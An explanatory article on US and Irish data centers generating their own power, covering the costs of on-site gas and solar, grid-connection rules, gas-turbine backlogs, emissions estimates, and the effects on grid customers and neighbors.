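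A data center with no grid connection does not have to wait in the queue. Meta has designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to PJM's grid. Such a site needs its own reserve capacity because no power plant runs all the time. A combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, is down for about 9% of the year, or 788 hours (S&P Global, 2026). If a 500 MW data center has ten 50 MW generators, and each is out of service 9% of the time independently of the others, all ten run at once only 39% of the time. With 14 generators, at least ten run 99.4% of the time. The 14 generators have 40% more capacity than the data center uses, which is within the IEA's range of 30% to 70%.

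Data center companies used to want power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's AI sites now aim for only 99%, which allows up to 88 hours. The lower target makes it much cheaper to power a site without the grid.

A data center can also be built next to an existing power plant and share its grid connection. Amazon plans to use 1,200 MW at a site beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. This arrangement uses existing lines, but the plant's other customers lose the power that goes to the data center, and the data center may need the grid when a reactor shuts down. Texas therefore reviews such deals, and the review includes a 120-day study of the effect on the grid. Regulators can refuse a deal or require the data center to cut its power use in emergencies.

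In December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules for shared connections unclear and ordered the operator to offer four kinds of service. For a 500 MW data center beside a power plant, they would work roughly like this:

- firm access to the grid for the full 500 MW
- non-firm access until the upgrades for that firm access are finished
- a firm right to a smaller amount, such as 100 MW
- a non-firm right to a set amount, when the grid has room

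Under the last two, the data center has to shut down most of its computing when the plant fails, unless it has other generators. In return, the grid may need fewer upgrades.

### Why developers pay more for power

The extra cost of on-site power is small compared with what a data center earns. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* compares $125 per MWh for on-site gas engines with $66 for grid power. For a 100 MW data center running constantly, the difference is about $52 million a year. Microsoft's contract with the data center company IREN is worth $9.7 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the same site would bring in an extra $970 million for each year it opened earlier.

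Most of that revenue goes on chips, buildings and staff. If a quarter is left, two extra years are worth $485 million. Three years of on-site power would add only $155 million to the site's costs, so a temporary plant would easily pay for itself. Twenty years would add about $1 billion, though later payments are worth less in today's money. A permanent plant is therefore much harder to justify if the grid connection is delayed by only a couple of years.

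Some published costs make on-site gas look cheaper than it is. S&P Global estimates $61 per MWh for a combined-cycle plant in Texas, but a single plant can't keep a data center running all year. In *Beyond the Grid*, Curcio (2026) estimates that generating power in such a plant costs $47 per MWh, while a complete supply, including charges for standby power, costs about $114.

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, include the cost of waiting in the price of electricity:

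Speed-adjusted cost = (capital costs + operating costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

They discount both the costs and the electricity to present values. They price lost computing at $2.40 per hour for each chip, the rental price of an Nvidia H100. At that rate, a year's delay costs a site with 100,000 chips $2.1 billion. Solar panels and batteries in West Texas would supply the site at 27 cents per kWh, several times the usual price of grid power. At that price, a year's electricity for the servers, excluding cooling, would cost only about $216 million.

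The grid is generally the cheapest way to power a data center if delays are ignored. When delays are counted, solar panels with batteries are cheapest in 85% of US locations, because a developer can build them in two years. The model assumes that a gas plant takes about four years and a grid connection 2.5 to 5 years. If a gas plant takes three years instead, solar with batteries is cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

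The model probably overstates the case for leaving the grid. It treats the chips as idle throughout construction, but a company that expects a delay can buy them later. Its grid wait times come from records of power plants, not data centers. Solar's lead over gas also depends on long waits for turbines, but many developers are using smaller engines instead. BloombergNEF finds that renewables have played an extremely limited role in on-site power because they need more land and can't produce power on demand. 1 GW of panels needs about 4,200 acres, according to Newkirk and colleagues' figures. An off-grid solar site also needs panel capacity far above its average demand.

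### How much is running

In March 2026, BloombergNEF counted 114 GW of gas plants planned at data centers worldwide, but only 2 GW was running, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By November, the planned total had risen to 181 GW, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

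In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas, who runs the data company Cleanview, used permits, company filings and satellite images to check 59 US projects with about 90 GW of planned capacity. By mid-2026, about 2 GW was running, most of it at xAI's two sites near Memphis. Another 1.2% was under construction and 36% had permits. The rest existed only as announcements or early plans. Thomas expects about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027.

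Some on-site power projects, like some projects in the connection queue, may never be built. The developer Fermi America describes a huge site as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable work there for months because the company hadn't signed a tenant. Forecasts also differ widely. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis think US data centers could have 40 GW of on-site power by 2028. BloombergNEF expects most data centers to have grid connections, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*.

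### Waiting for a turbine instead

Demand from technology companies accounts for nearly all of the $28 billion in gas turbine orders for on-site power, according to the IEA. At an assumed price of $1,000 per kilowatt, that would buy 28 GW, about a sixth of the US capacity that developers have announced.

Developers who order large turbines now also face long waits. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company had a backlog of that size in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. A turbine delivered then would not provide power sooner than the grid for a data center that can connect in 2030. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy had almost 70 GW on order and quoted waits of three years or more.

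Mitsubishi has orders for 35 GW of large gas turbines and plans to double its manufacturing capacity (Penrod, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*, 2026). But Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last through 2035, according to Penrod's *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (2026). The IEA finds that orders from the United States and the Middle East are leaving fewer turbines for other countries.

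Developers are getting around the shortage with truck-mounted generators, refurbished turbines and piston engines. One company that normally sells engines for cruise ships has agreed to power a data center. The smaller machines arrive sooner but burn more gas for the same electricity.

Data centers' own power plants also need fuel and permits. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant at one of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate sites, and the site will probably miss its 2027 opening date. In New Jersey, the data center company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant. Nebius needs that plant to deliver seven of the nine batches of computing it promised Microsoft under a $17.4 billion contract.

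### Would the gas plants raise US power emissions by 10%?

BloombergNEF estimates that the announced gas plants at US data centers would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total if developers built and operated all of them. But it also puts the plants' annual emissions at 345 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is 23% of the sector's 2025 total of 1,485 million tons (Day and Chediak, 2026, *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*).

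The 10% is probably net of what the grid would have emitted to supply the same data centers. Hausfather (2026) calculates in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* that gas engines and simple-cycle turbines, which don't reuse their exhaust heat, emit 63% to 80% more than average US grid power, counting methane leaks. If all 345 million tons came from such plants, grid power for the same sites would emit 192 to 212 million tons. The difference is 9% to 10% of the sector's emissions.

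Day and Chediak's 20% is a gross figure, based on 126 GW of plants running at 60% of capacity. They also calculate that emissions could rise by a third if the plants ran at full capacity. The plants are unlikely to do so, because a site with 40% more capacity than its peak demand uses at most 71% of that capacity on average.

Developers are also very unlikely to build every plant. Even with 70% more capacity than demand, 165 GW of plants could supply a constant 97 GW, four times the demand growth the IEA expects from all US data centers by 2030. The table scales BloombergNEF's 10% down to smaller totals, assuming the same mix of plants and hours of use.

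| On-site capacity running | Added emissions, as a share of the US power sector's in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 165 GW, everything announced | 10% |
| 40 GW, SemiAnalysis's projection for 2028 | 2.4% |
| 13 GW, Thomas's high case for the end of 2027 | 0.8% |
| 5 GW, Thomas's low case for the end of 2027 | 0.3% |

Emissions also depend on the equipment. Hausfather finds that fuel cells and on-site combined-cycle plants emit only 7% to 10% more than the average US grid. But among the projects with known equipment, simple-cycle turbines and engines make up about 80% of capacity. Near Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal supplies nearly 60% of the grid's power, engines and turbines emit about as much as the grid.

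A small increase can last a long time if temporary plants stay in use, and BloombergNEF warns that they might. Suppose fuel and maintenance make up half of the $125 per MWh that on-site gas costs. Once the owner has paid for the engines, running them costs $62.50 per MWh, slightly less than grid power at $66, so the owner has little reason to switch. The emissions gap between on-site gas and the grid would also widen as utilities add cleaner plants.

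### Ireland's bargain

Ireland requires new data centers to have their own power supply as a condition of connecting to the grid. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists criteria that the regulator adopted on December 12, 2025, for data centers that want to draw more than 10 MVA. A new data center must have generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its maximum grid demand. The plant must also sell into the wholesale market, unlike plants in the American off-grid model. The policy replaces the 2021 direction that led to the long wait in Dublin. It covers every new application, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025).

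Suppose a data center wants to draw up to 100 MW, and its owner or a partner builds a 100 MW gas plant nearby. On a cold, still evening, the data center adds 100 MW to national demand and the plant adds 100 MW to supply. On a windy night, the plant can stay off while the data center runs on cheaper wind power. If the data center drew 100 MW all year, the renewables rule would also require it to match 80% of its consumption, or 701 GWh, with new renewable generation. That would take about 267 MW of wind farms running at 30% of their capacity on average.

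A battery could also match the 100 MW, but typically for only a few hours, so it would help less during a windless week. That is one reason to expect the policy to bring new gas plants. The policy doesn't remove every local constraint. A plant can't help a data center in Dublin if the line between them is full, and the regulator's criteria include the site's location. Developers will also have to wait for turbines, as other buyers do.

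### What other customers gain and lose

A 1 GW data center that stays off the grid adds nothing to the grid's peak demand. This helps in PJM's region, where the auction for the year starting in June 2027 left the operator about 6.5 GW short of its target, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A temporary plant could later help everyone by supplying the grid at peak times, if its owner keeps it and gets permission to export power.

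However, separate plants waste scarce turbines. PJM aims for a reserve of about 20% because thousands of customers share it, while an isolated site needs 30% to 70%. Serving 1 GW of demand therefore takes roughly 1.2 GW of capacity on the grid and 1.3 to 1.7 GW off it. Utilities also can't buy the turbines that go to isolated data centers, so they can't use them to serve other customers.

When a data center stays off the grid, the effect on other customers' network bills depends on what it would have cost to connect the site. They miss out on a saving if the connection would have lowered the average network cost, but avoid an increase if it would have raised that average.

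A site that uses the grid only as backup can shift costs to others, because the utility needs the same lines whether the data center draws 500 MW all year or for one week. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, FERC's December order limits the transmission costs that such sites can avoid. Mondaq's *FERC mandates new transmission services to accommodate data centers* reports that the order also makes every data center that shares a plant's connection pay for services that keep the grid in balance and restart it after a blackout.

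Gas plants can also harm the people who live near them. They emit fine particles linked to heart and lung problems, and nitrogen oxides that aggravate respiratory disease, according to Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity*. Some of Vantage's neighbors in Virginia live a few hundred feet from turbines that run day and night and, they say, sound like jet engines. Near Memphis, xAI has run some of its turbines without permits and is still in legal disputes over the site, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026).

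Data centers with their own gas plants are also exposed to gas prices. Newkirk and colleagues find that the difference between the cheapest and most expensive gas in the continental United States changes the cost of on-site power by 8 to 11 cents per kWh. Unlike a grid, an isolated gas-fired site can't use more wind, coal or nuclear power when gas is expensive. If it depends on a single pipeline, a pipeline failure can shut it down however many spare generators it has.
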